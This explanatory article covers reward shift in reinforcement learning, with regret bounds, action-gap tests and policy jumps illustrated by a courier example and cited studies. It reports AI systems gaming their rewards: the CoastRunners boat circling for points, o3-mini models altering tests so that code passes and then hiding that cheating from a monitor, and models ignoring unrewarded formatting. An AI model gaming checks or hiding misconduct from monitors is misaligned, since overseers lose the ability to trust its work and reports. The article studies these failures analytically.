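# Reward shift between training and deployment: how a changed reward function affects the gap between trained and optimal behaviour

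## One trained policy, two reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. People write the reward function themselves or fit it to human judgements. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Reward shift occurs when people train a policy on one reward function and then judge it by another. The policy may do badly under the second function even if it is optimal under the first.

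### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s (the situations that can arise), a set of actions a, a starting state or a distribution over starting states, transition dynamics, and a reward function r(s, a). The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return, J_r(π), is the expected total reward from the start, averaged over any randomness in the policy and the dynamics.

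Total reward over endless time could be infinite, so the theory needs a convention to keep it finite. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, stop each episode after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, let the process run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount γ is at least 0 and below 1. The two conventions can give the same total. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same as ten undiscounted steps.

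An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on return. To find one it helps to have a value function, which gives the expected return from a state onwards under some policy. The most useful variant is the optimal action value Q*(s, a): the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)],

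where s′ is the next state and E averages over the chances of reaching it. With a finite horizon the discount drops out and Q* also depends on how many steps remain. Whoever knows Q* can act optimally by taking, in every state, the action with the highest value. The action gap is the margin by which that action wins: the difference in Q* between the best and the second-best action.

A second way to write the return is more convenient when the reward changes. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Then J_r(π) is the sum of n(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. Scaled to add up to 1, these counts form the policy's visitation distribution. For endless processes, Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, use a discounted version over states, in which a visit at time t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t. The counts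 depend only on the policy and the dynamics, so changing the reward function changes r(s, a) but not n(s, a).

### The courier and the two roads

Suppose a courier makes ten deliveries and picks road A or road B for each. Nothing carries over between deliveries, so there is a single state. There are two actions, H = 10 and no discount. During training, each delivery earns 0.55 by road A and 0.50 by road B. In deployment, A earns 0.45 and B earns 0.60.

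Call the training reward r and the deployment reward r′. The shift size φ is the largest absolute difference between r and r′ over all states and actions, including those that the policy never tries. Here both roads move by 0.1, in opposite directions, so φ = 0.1. (The phrase "reward shift" has a second use in reinforcement learning, for the practice of adding one constant to every reward. The sense that matters for deployment is the wider one, any difference between r and r′.)

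Two quantities then describe how well a policy does:

- training regret = max J_r − J_r(π), the return under r by which the policy falls short of the best policy for r;
- deployment regret = max J_r′ − J_r′(π), the same shortfall with r′ in place of r.

A courier who learned from r always takes road A. The table compares that policy with two others.

| Policy | Return under r | Training regret | Return under r′ | Deployment regret |
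| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 5.50 | 0 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| Coin toss each time | 5.25 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| Always B | 5.00 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 0 |

The trained policy has zero training regret and the highest deployment regret of any possible policy. Learning succeeded, but the training objective doesn't include the deployment reward, so reducing training regret to zero puts no limit on deployment regret. More data or training steps would not have helped, and in this example they would have increased deployment regret. A half-trained courier who still tosses a coin has a deployment regret of 0.75. Finishing the training raises the expected reward under r by 0.25 but lowers it under r′ by another 0.75.

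The regret of 1.50 has two parts. The trained policy's return falls by 1.00, from 5.50 to 4.50, because road A now earns less. The best attainable return rises by 0.50, from 5.50 to 6.00, because road B now earns more. Someone who tracks only the courier's return will notice the first change and miss the second, since the courier never takes road B. A fall in return also doesn't by itself show that regret has risen. If deployment had taken 0.1 off both roads, the return would have fallen by the same 1.00 and the regret would have stayed at zero.

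Adding up differences in Q* one decision at a time gives the same answer. At the first delivery, under r, road A is worth 0.55 + 9 × 0.55 = 5.50 and road B is worth 0.50 + 9 × 0.55 = 5.45, an action gap of 0.05 in favour of A. Under r′, A is worth 0.45 + 9 × 0.60 = 5.85 and B is worth 6.00, a gap of 0.15 in favour of B. Each delivery by road A therefore loses 0.15, and ten lose 1.50. In general, regret is the sum, over the states the policy actually reaches, of the Q* of the best action minus the Q* of the action taken. Qian and colleagues build their measure of an agent's rationality in deployment from these per-step losses.

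### Where the second reward comes from

The simplest way to end up with two reward functions is to change one's mind after training. Language model developers now do this publicly. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and the company's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Spec alongside its models. GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach ChatGPT users on 9 July 2026, and on 18 August OpenAI revised the Spec, with clearer principles for relational conversations with teenagers, guidance on questions that rest on false premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. A larger revision followed on 29 October, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect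 the new text. Anthropic had replaced its own document for the Claude models in January, and its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the rewritten text as a crucial part of training.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compared the October revision with the earlier version and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, though individual clauses changed. The principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects moved from root level, which users cannot override, to user level, which they can (thezvi regrets this, but passes on the view that it makes no functional difference). Because φ is a maximum, one reversed clause can make it large even if the rest of the text stays the same.

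A document differs from a reward function, though. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec an interface, not an implementation, and doesn't specify how training turns its clauses into a reward signal. The company also tries to write the Spec zero to three months ahead of its models, so part of any gap between text and behaviour is intentional. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap, including the lag between a revision and the next round of training, training that teaches the wrong behaviour by mistake, and rare situations that training leaves out.

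*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) comes closest to turning the Model Spec into a numerical reward. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses or focus areas. A grader model scores each answer five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. If compliance earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and every prompt has a compliant answer, GPT-4o's deployment regret is 0.28 per prompt. It is unknown how much of that regret comes from revisions to the Spec and how much from GPT-4o failing to comply with the old text as well. Guo and Wolfe expect some improvement across generations simply because the Spec changed after the older models were trained. OpenAI calls this effect small, but neither source gives a figure for it.

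The shift is easier to write down when the reward is a weighted sum of several objectives. In Sharma and colleagues' cancer example, one hospital puts a drug's efficacy first, while a palliative ward gives more weight to side effects. With weight w on efficacy R₁ and 1 − w on R₂, a penalty for side effects, changing the weight from w to w′ changes the reward by (w′ − w)(R₁ − R₂). In an invented example, an aggressive treatment has R₁ = 1 and R₂ = −1, and a mild one has R₁ = 0.5 and R₂ = 0. At w = 0.8 the aggressive treatment scores 0.6 and the mild one 0.4, but at w = 0.5 they score 0 and 0.25. The mild treatment is now better, but a policy trained at w = 0.8 would still prescribe the aggressive one, whose score changed more.

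Hossain and colleagues tested this kind of shift on simulated walking robots. They froze a controller after training and then scored it under three sets of weights on forward speed, control cost and staying upright: (1, 0.1, 0.1) for speed, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for balance and (0.1, 1, 0.1) for efficiency. They have in mind a policy that has already been approved and would need approval again if changed. The experiment is an imperfect example because the controller learned by copying recorded actions. It never maximised any reward, so only its deployment regret has a clear meaning.

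A reward shift can occur without anyone revising the reward function, because the training reward is often a proxy that developers use when they cannot easily compute the intended reward. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the player is meant to finish the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average. Its training regret was probably low, but its deployment regret, with finishing the race as the intended reward, was close to the maximum. A proxy like this may work well under light training but fail as optimisation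 gets stronger.

Training can also leave open which reward the policy has learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right end and often passed the coin. The developers' reward was for reaching the coin throughout, but a reward for reaching the right end fits the agent's behaviour in training equally well. The two rewards differed only on levels outside the training data, so success in training could not show which one the agent had learned. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI warns that language models can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and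 then behave differently in new situations.

The courier example can represent a revised reward or a proxy, but not the CoinRun case, because r and r′ disagree about road A, which the courier used throughout training. To represent the CoinRun case, suppose that road B was closed during training and that A earns 0.55 in both training and deployment. Any reward function that gives 0.55 for A then fits the training record perfectly, whatever it gives for B. If B opens in deployment and earns 0.60, a courier who keeps to A earns 0.05 less per delivery than on B, or 0.50 less in all. Inspecting the training record could not have revealed this loss, because the data did not cover the situation in which B is open.

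### Changed dynamics are a separate problem

So far, only the reward function has changed, while the environment has stayed fixed. Qian and colleagues study the reverse case, in which transition probabilities and starting states differ between training and deployment. They bound the environment's contribution to the resulting gap using Wasserstein distances, which measure how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If road A floods, the courier ends up in states that training never produced, whereas a change in the rates of pay alone leaves a frozen policy's visitation distribution the same. Anyone with a log of the policy's trips can then rescore them under r′ to estimate J_r′(π) without collecting new data. Estimating the best attainable return requires a model of the dynamics, because that return may depend on roads that nobody took. This is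 why Sharma and colleagues learn how patients respond to treatment and then plan again when the priorities change. A change in the dynamics can also alter the reward function r(s, a), even at the same rates of pay, if the reward depends on the next state, because r(s, a) is then an average over next states.

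## When a changed reward changes the best action

The courier's best road changed because the pay on the two roads moved by 0.1 in opposite directions. If it had moved by only 0.02, road A would have stayed the better choice. One can predict which changes alter the best action by using the Bellman equation to trace how the reward difference affects Q*, and then how the change in Q* affects the choice between actions.

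### How far Q* can move

Write Q for the optimal action value under r and Q′ for the optimal action value under r′. Let D be the largest absolute difference between the two over all states and actions. Both satisfy the Bellman equation with the same dynamics, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

Q(s, a) − Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) − r′(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, ·) − max Q′(s′, ·)].

The reward difference on the right is at most φ in size. The difference between the two maxima is at most D, because a maximum moves no more than its arguments. If every number in a list changes by at most D, the number that used to be largest has lost at most D, and no number can now exceed the old maximum by more than D. Every difference on the left is therefore at most φ + γD. That includes the largest one, so D ≤ φ + γD, which rearranges to

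D ≤ φ/(1 − γ).

With a finite horizon H, the same subtraction shows that the difference in values at each step is at most φ plus the bound for the next step. The values therefore differ by at most φ at the last step, 2φ at the step before, and (H − h + 1)φ at step h.

Mathematicians call this property Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Here the multiple is 1/(1 − γ). The result is standard in dynamic programming, and *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses it as the first step in analysing how policies depend on rewards. No smaller multiple works in general, because adding φ to every reward raises every Q* by exactly φ/(1 − γ). Most shifts move the values by less. For the courier, φ = 0.1 and the bound at the first delivery is 1.00, but road A's value rose by only 0.35 and road B's by 0.55.

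### The action-gap test

Pokou (2026) proves in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* that any disturbance that changes each value of Q* by at most ε leaves the best action unchanged in every state where the action gap exceeds 2ε. The factor of two is needed because the best action's value may fall by ε while the next-best action's value rises by ε. When the bound on the change in Q* is substituted for ε, the best action stays optimal if its gap exceeds 2φ/(1 − γ), or 2(H − h + 1)φ at step h of a finite episode.

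The gaps depend only on the training reward, so a developer who knows them needs only φ to test a proposed revision. If the policy was optimal for r and every state it reaches passes the test, its deployment regret is zero, even if states it never reaches fail.

When states vary continuously, some of them usually fail the test. A heating controller, for example, switches on below some temperature and off above it. Pokou proves that if Q* is continuous, the action gap is zero at such a boundary, so states close enough to it fail however small φ is.

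At the courier's first delivery, the test is ten times stricter than necessary. The action gap is 0.05 and ten steps remain, so the test requires 20φ < 0.05 and guarantees that the best choice stays the same only for φ below 0.0025. The choice in fact changes only when φ exceeds 0.025, which makes 0.55 − φ less than 0.50 + φ. The test is this strict because it allows for the worst case, in which the nine later deliveries lose 9φ after road A and gain 9φ after road B. Both roads lead to the same nine deliveries, so any change in their value cancels out of the comparison. At the last delivery nothing follows, and the test gives the exact threshold, 0.025.

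Suppose instead that the courier must choose one road at the start for all ten deliveries. The gap at that decision is 5.50 − 5.00 = 0.50. The test now requires 20φ < 0.50, or φ < 0.025, and the choice flips at exactly φ = 0.025. The horizon is the same in both versions, but here the two actions lead to different futures.

If the dynamics are known, the bound can account for this overlap. Let d be the total variation distance between the next-state distributions of the best action and a rival, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Only that share can lead to different futures, so the gap between the two actions shrinks by at most 2φ(1 + γd/(1 − γ)). This equals 2φ when d = 0 and the original 2φ/(1 − γ) when d = 1.

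The direction of the change also matters. *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) studies the case in which a designer steers an agent towards preferred outcomes by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to a weight β times a cost between 0 and C. The penalty can lower the value of the best action but can't raise the value of any other, so the gap only has to exceed βC/(1 − γ), rather than twice that amount, for the best action to stay the same. In the paper's one-step example, one action earns 1 and has a cost of log 4, about 1.39, while the other earns 0 and has no cost. The condition holds for every β below 1/1.39, about 0.72, and the best action changes at exactly that weight.

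Over longer tasks, the test may be unable to confirm that even a small penalty leaves the best action unchanged. Wu and colleagues also trained agents in DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With a distance-based penalty at β = 0.01, agents succeeded 98% of the time after two million steps, averaged over three training runs, against 90.5% without the penalty. Before it is multiplied by β, the penalty can approach 6.9 per step. At a discount of 0.99 (an assumption for illustration), the required action gap would be about 0.01 × 6.9/0.01 = 6.9. The task's reward is at most 1, so no action gap can be that large. The success rates don't establish whether the optimal policy stayed the same, and Wu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. They also point out that the test is of little practical use unless someone knows the action gap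 and the upper limit on the unscaled penalty.

### The exact set of rewards that keep a policy optimal

The action-gap test reduces the reward change to one number, φ. If the dynamics are fully known, one can instead work out exactly which reward functions keep a given policy optimal. A policy is optimal from every state if and only if, in each state, taking a different action once and then resuming the policy would not raise the expected return. For a fixed policy, expected returns are weighted sums of the rewards, so this condition amounts to one linear inequality in the rewards for each state and alternative action.

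Ng and Russell derived these conditions in 2000 for inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) rewrote them as limits on how far a reward function can change before a policy stops being optimal. If road A gives reward a and road B gives reward b, always taking road A is optimal when a ≥ b. The training rewards (0.55, 0.50) meet this condition, and still would if both rose by 5, but the deployment rewards (0.45, 0.60) do not.

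In general, the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities form a convex region with flat sides. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number keeps a reward function in the region, and the average of two reward functions in the region is also in it. The all-zero reward function is in every policy's region, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

Oh and Kim study decision processes in which the designer knows only the limits within which the reward lies. The possible rewards divide into policy regions, each containing the rewards for which a particular policy is optimal. Their algorithm finds an optimal policy for one reward function and computes the boundaries of its region. It then steps just across each boundary, solves the problem again, and continues until it finds no new policies. The running time is proportional to the number of policies that are optimal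 for some possible reward, which is often much larger than the number of state-action pairs.

Oh and Kim also warn against relying on the standard sensitivity analysis in linear-programming software, which gives a safe range for each reward separately. For the courier, it would allow road A's pay to fall by 0.05 or road B's pay to rise by 0.05. But if both changes happen together, 0.025 each is enough to reach the boundary.

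When a single parameter controls the reward, the regions become intervals. In the cancer example, weight w on efficacy gives the aggressive treatment a score of w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1 and the mild one 0.5w. The two scores are equal at w = 2/3. Lowering w from 0.80 to 0.70 leaves the best treatment unchanged, but lowering it from 0.67 to 0.66 changes it for every patient. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) proves that if the values of a finite set of policies depend linearly on one parameter, the parameter's range splits into intervals, with a single policy optimal throughout each.

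### Why the policy can jump

At w = 2/3 both treatments score 1/3. The best attainable score is the higher of two straight lines, so it bends there without jumping, but the best treatment switches from one to the other. In general, the maximum of several scores changes continuously as the scores change, while the action that attains it can switch abruptly.

Xu generalises this argument. Because Q* moves only a little when the reward does, an action that was clearly worse than the best cannot become optimal after a small enough change. But an action that was tied for best can stop being optimal if the change puts it at even a slight disadvantage, so the set of optimal actions can shrink suddenly. If every state has a single best action throughout some neighbourhood of the reward function, the optimal policy depends continuously on the reward there. With finitely many states and actions, the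 policy therefore stays the same under small enough shifts.

Where actions tie, Xu constructs a jump as follows.

1. Take a reward function r under which actions a₁ and a₂ tie for best in some state s₀, and suppose that the policy chooses a₁.
2. Add a small ε to the optimal value of a₂ in s₀ and leave all other action values as they were. Call the result Q_ε.
3. Solve the Bellman equation backwards for the reward that produces these values: r_ε(s, a) = Q_ε(s, a) − γ · E[max Q_ε(s′, ·)]. The equation has only one solution for each reward function, so Q_ε is the optimal action value for r_ε.
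4. Compare the rewards. They differ by at most (1 + γ)ε, and for every positive ε the only best action in s₀ is a₂.

As ε shrinks to zero, the reward function approaches r, but the optimal policy keeps choosing a₂ instead of returning to a₁. Raising the reward for one action would normally change the value of every earlier state that can lead to it. Starting from the values and solving backwards for the rewards avoids this, because the solution adjusts the other rewards to cancel those changes.

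Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If m tied actions are equally likely, breaking the tie in favour of one action moves (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half. Wu and colleagues make the related point that when several optimal policies have different costs, no positive penalty weight keeps them all optimal.

An exact tie between two roads would be a coincidence, but Xu argues that ties are common in language models. There, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, many different chains of reasoning earn the same reward. However, Xu's formal model has a discount below 1, which makes a reward at the end of a longer answer worth slightly less. Answers of different lengths therefore tie exactly only if there is no discount.

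### What a jump costs

Suppose that both roads pay 0.55 per delivery and the courier uses road A. The employer then adds 0.001 per delivery for road B. The optimal policy moves all ten deliveries to B, but a courier who stays on A earns only 0.01 less in total under the new pay, and one who moves to B loses nothing under the old pay. In general, if two policies have equal returns under r, their returns under a nearby r′ differ by at most a small multiple of φ.

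The jump can cause a large loss under a third reward function. Suppose each trip along road B disturbs the residents, a harm worth 0.40. Counting pay at the old rates minus harm, ten trips by road A are worth 5.50 and ten by road B only 1.50, so a bonus of 0.001 has caused a loss of 4.00. No analysis of the two pay scales could have predicted this loss, because neither includes the harm.

Xu considers a training reward that omits part of the true reward. Suppose the policy reaches a state where some action is optimal under the training reward and would also earn more of the omitted reward than the policy does. The policy is then suboptimal under the true reward, because it could switch to that action without losing any training reward. Xu calls the result the "clever slacker". An example is a model that answers correctly but ignores the requested format because the reward covers only correctness.

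Designers can also make use of ties. A small bonus for the right format selects the well-formatted answers among the correct ones. Xu gives the example of length-control training by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), who reward a correct answer with 1 and subtract 0.0003 for each token above or below a target length. The penalty acts as a tie-breaker only when the deviation is small. It reaches 0.3 at 1,000 tokens off target and exceeds the reward for a correct answer beyond about 3,300 tokens.

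### Smoothing the change with entropy

Policies jump because they put all their probability on the best action. Entropy regularisation gives them a reason not to. In each state it adds α times the entropy of the policy to the reward, where the entropy −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy then has the softmax form

π(a|s) = exp(Q_α(s, a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q_α(s, b)/α),

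where Q_α is the action value with the entropy bonus included. The parameter α, called the temperature, sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and as α approaches zero it concentrates on the best action. Exactly tied actions get equal probability.

Xu proves that this policy changes smoothly with the reward. The Bellman equation for Q_α replaces the maximum with α · log Σ exp(Q_α/α), which also moves no more than its arguments, so the earlier proof carries over and Q_α moves by at most φ/(1 − γ). With two actions, the probability of choosing one of them rises by at most 1/(4α) for each unit of difference in value. That difference changes by at most twice the movement of the values. Multiplying these limits gives a total variation distance between the old and new policies of at most

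φ / (2α(1 − γ)).

Xu shows that the same limit holds for any number of actions.

For the courier, the probabilities depend only on the difference in pay, because both roads lead to the same future. In the table, road A pays φ less than its original rate and road B pays φ more.

| Temperature α | Share of road A under r | Return lost under r, ten deliveries | Share of road A at φ = 0.024 | Share of road A at φ = 0.026 |
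| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.003 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 73.1% | 0.134 | 51% | 49% |

The courier loses some return by sometimes taking the worse road. Lowering the temperature α from 0.5 to 0.1 makes this loss about 40 times smaller, from 0.134 to 0.003 per delivery. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the loss generally falls exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem. Earlier estimates had it falling only in proportion to α. For the courier, a proportional estimate of α log 2 per delivery would allow losses of 0.35 and 0.07 at the same two temperatures.

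A low temperature therefore loses little return, but it makes the policy more sensitive to the reward. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, Xu's limit on the total variation distance is 5,000φ. That distance can never exceed 1, so the limit gives no information once φ reaches 0.0002. The policy still changes continuously with the reward, but to an observer the change could look much like a jump.

Smoothness doesn't protect a reward that training leaves out, either. In the example with the residents, softmax splits the deliveries evenly between two equally paid roads, and the expected return under the third reward is 3.50. That is better than 1.50 but still 2.00 below the best. (Entropy regularisation does give some protection against an adversary who can change the reward within limits.)

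Language model training more often penalizes the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. If this penalty has weight α, the optimal policy is the same softmax with each term multiplied by the starting model's probability for that action. Tied actions then keep the relative probabilities they had before training. The same smoothness limit applies because the starting probabilities only add constants to the exponents.

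### The evidence from language models

Xu's most direct evidence comes from three models trained from a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model that handles text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general tasks, and each class had its own reward model. Model-1 and Model-2 used the same data in the same proportions and differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 used Model-1's reward models, but Xu's team removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to label as unsafe or normal. They sampled eight responses per prompt, trained for one epoch and used a KL weight of 0.001.

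Both changes led to what Xu describes as large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training distribution. The benchmark scores appear only in a chart, and Xu doesn't quantify the change to the reward model, so readers can't compare the size of that change with the size of its effect. Xu also trained only one model per condition. Xu notes elsewhere that noise in training can make runs differ, but didn't repeat runs with identical rewards to measure that noise. Two training frameworks did give comparable training curves and final performance, which suggests that the noise was modest.

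With the KL penalty, the smoothness limit is φ/(2 × 0.001) = 500φ if a whole response counts as one action, because nothing comes after it. The ideal policy for this training objective is therefore a continuous but very steep function of the reward, and the limit no longer rules out any change in the policy once φ reaches 0.002. The experiment supports the claim that trained models are sensitive to small changes in their reward models, but it doesn't show a true discontinuity or trace the differences to tied actions. A more direct test would progressively shrink the change to the reward model, with several runs at each size, and check whether the resulting policies converge.

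For the paper's other cases, Xu reinterprets other researchers' results. OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that checked only whether the tests passed, and attempts to cheat by altering the tests rose to nearly 80%. When they penalised reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating, the models cheated less often, but the monitor almost never caught the cheating that remained. Xu interprets the move from open to hidden cheating as a jump between policies, but concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown.

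Fu and colleagues (2025) found that training for correct reasoning made models worse at following instructions. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, while the share of answers that met every constraint in the request fell from 15.95% to 10.48%. The omitted-reward argument explains why training didn't prevent this fall, but it doesn't predict the fall. If answers earn the same reward whether or not they meet the constraints, the training reward doesn't favour either kind.

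Wen and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer example of a mistaken reward. After they trained a model on human preferences, its performance as judged by human evaluators rose by 9.4 points, while its actual performance fell by 1.8. Optimising a reward that favours persuasive errors can produce this pattern without any ties or sudden jumps. Xu calls evidence from experiments that changed the training data mixture only suggestive, because nobody knows how much those changes altered the effective reward. Xu also acknowledges that no systematic experiments have yet tested the theory's predictions quantitatively.

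## How much return a reward shift can cost

A tiny change in the reward can abruptly change the optimal policy, but the return of a fixed policy changes only in proportion to the change in reward. This makes it possible to bound the loss without knowing which action is best after the change.

### The regret identity

Let π be the trained policy and π′ a policy that is optimal for the deployment reward. Write n and n′ for their expected visit counts and Δ for the reward change r′ − r. Because a return is the sum of counts times rewards, replacing r with r′ adds Σ n(s, a) · Δ(s, a) to the return of π and Σ n′(s, a) · Δ(s, a) to the return of π′. Subtracting the new return of π from that of π′ gives

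deployment regret = [J_r(π′) − J_r(π)] + Σ (n′(s, a) − n(s, a)) · Δ(s, a).

The bracket compares the two policies under the old reward. It can't exceed the training regret, because π′ earns no more under r than the best policy for r does. If π was optimal for r, the bracket is zero or negative.

Dividing the counts by H gives each policy's visitation distribution, so the sum is H times the reward change weighted by the difference between the two distributions. If both policies take an action equally often in some state, changing its reward there does not affect the sum.

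For the courier, π′ always takes road B, Δ is −0.1 on road A and Δ is +0.1 on road B.

| Trained policy | Bracket | Weighted reward change | Deployment regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | −0.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Coin toss each time | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Always B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### A bound that grows with the horizon

In an episode of H steps the counts of each policy add up to H, and no reward changes by more than φ. The change can therefore raise the return of π′ by at most Hφ and lower the return of π by at most Hφ. Together with the limit on the bracket, this gives

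deployment regret ≤ training regret + 2Hφ.

Swapping r and r′ in the argument gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two regrets differ by at most 2Hφ. With discounting, the counts sum to 1/(1 − γ) instead of H, and the bound becomes 2φ/(1 − γ).

The bound grows with the horizon, but so does the maximum return. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above H, so 2Hφ is a fraction 2φ of that maximum. A shift of 0.01 can therefore reduce the return by at most 2% of the maximum, whether the episode has ten steps or a thousand. Once φ reaches 0.5, the bound is at least H, which the loss could never exceed anyway.

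Using the largest absolute difference, φ, often makes the bound looser than necessary. Both sets of counts add up to H, so subtracting the same constant from every Δ(s, a) leaves the weighted sum unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint between the largest and smallest Δ, the remaining differences are at most half the gap between those two values in size. The range of r′ − r, which is its largest value minus its smallest, can therefore replace 2φ in the bound, and it never exceeds 2φ. If deployment lowers the reward on both roads by 0.1, 2Hφ is 2.0 but the range is zero, so the new bound correctly gives no loss.

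The range version requires episodes of equal length. In a game that stops when the player reaches a goal, a constant bonus per step gives the player a reason to delay, so it can change the best policy even though its range is zero. The 2Hφ version still holds there, because no policy can collect the change in reward more than H times.

Knowing the environment can tighten the bound further. Suppose road B is open for only three of the ten deliveries. All policies then make the other seven deliveries the same way, so at most 30% of their visits can differ, and the bound falls from 2.0 to 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The actual regret is 0.45.

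Planning algorithms sometimes shift the reward on purpose. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, study methods that estimate the transition probabilities from samples and then solve the estimated problem. One variant adds a random amount between 0 and ξ to each reward before solving it. Leaving aside errors in the estimated transitions, the range version shows that the resulting policy loses at most ξ per step under the original reward. (Other bounds, such as the one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), replace the largest difference with a distance between the reward functions.)

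### When the loss reaches the bound

The trained courier's regret is 1.50, which is 0.50 below the bound of 2.00. This difference is the bracketed term, which is how much less the courier would have earned under the old pay by always taking road B instead of always taking road A.

Let g be how much more reward road A gave than road B per delivery in training, which has been 0.05 so far. If deployment again lowers road A's reward by 0.1 and raises road B's by 0.1, the regret is 10 × (0.2 − g), as long as g is below 0.2. The regret is 1.90 at g = 0.01 and approaches 2.00 as g shrinks to zero. If the roads tie in training and the courier settled on A, the regret is exactly 2.00. This equals 2Hφ, so no smaller multiple of Hφ can bound the regret in general.

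A policy can lose the most return when its training return was only slightly higher than that of a very different policy. A larger gap reduces the loss because the reward change must first make up the difference, and if g exceeds 0.2 the courier loses nothing. If two policies go to the same places, the reward change affects their returns equally, so it can't change which one is better, however close their training returns were.

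Training regret can add in full to the loss from a reward shift. Suppose training failed and the courier always takes road B, which gives a training regret of 0.50. If deployment adds 0.1 to road A's reward and takes 0.1 off road B's, road A earns 0.65 and road B earns 0.40. The deployment regret is then 2.50, which is the training regret plus 2.00 from the shift. Under the original shift, the same courier has no deployment regret. Better training lowers the worst possible loss over all shifts of a given size, even though it raises the loss under some of them.

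### Older bounds start from errors in values

The factor of two also appears in research on imperfect value functions. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent with an estimate of the optimal value of each state, wrong by at most ε everywhere. The agent chooses the action that looks best according to the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. They prove that this agent's discounted return falls short of the optimum by at most

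2γε/(1 − γ),

which improves on an earlier result by Bertsekas (1987) by a factor of γ.

The argument starts with a single decision, where the chosen action must look at least as good as the truly best one. The estimate of future return can be too high by up to γε for the chosen action and too low by the same amount for the best action, so the choice loses at most 2γε. The agent may repeat an error of this size at every later step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2γε/(1 − γ).

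At a discount of 0.99 the multiplier is 198. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates the result to mean that a 1% error in the value function causes at most a 198% error in policy value, and calls the bound pessimistic but finite. If rewards are never negative and the percentages are relative to the highest possible value, the loss cannot exceed 100%, so a 198% bound rules nothing out.

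Singh and Yee also cover an agent whose estimates of the immediate rewards are wrong by up to α. The bound then becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). If the agent has the exact optimal values for r′ but uses the old immediate rewards, then ε = 0 and α = φ, and the bound is 2φ/(1 − γ), the same as the linear bound.

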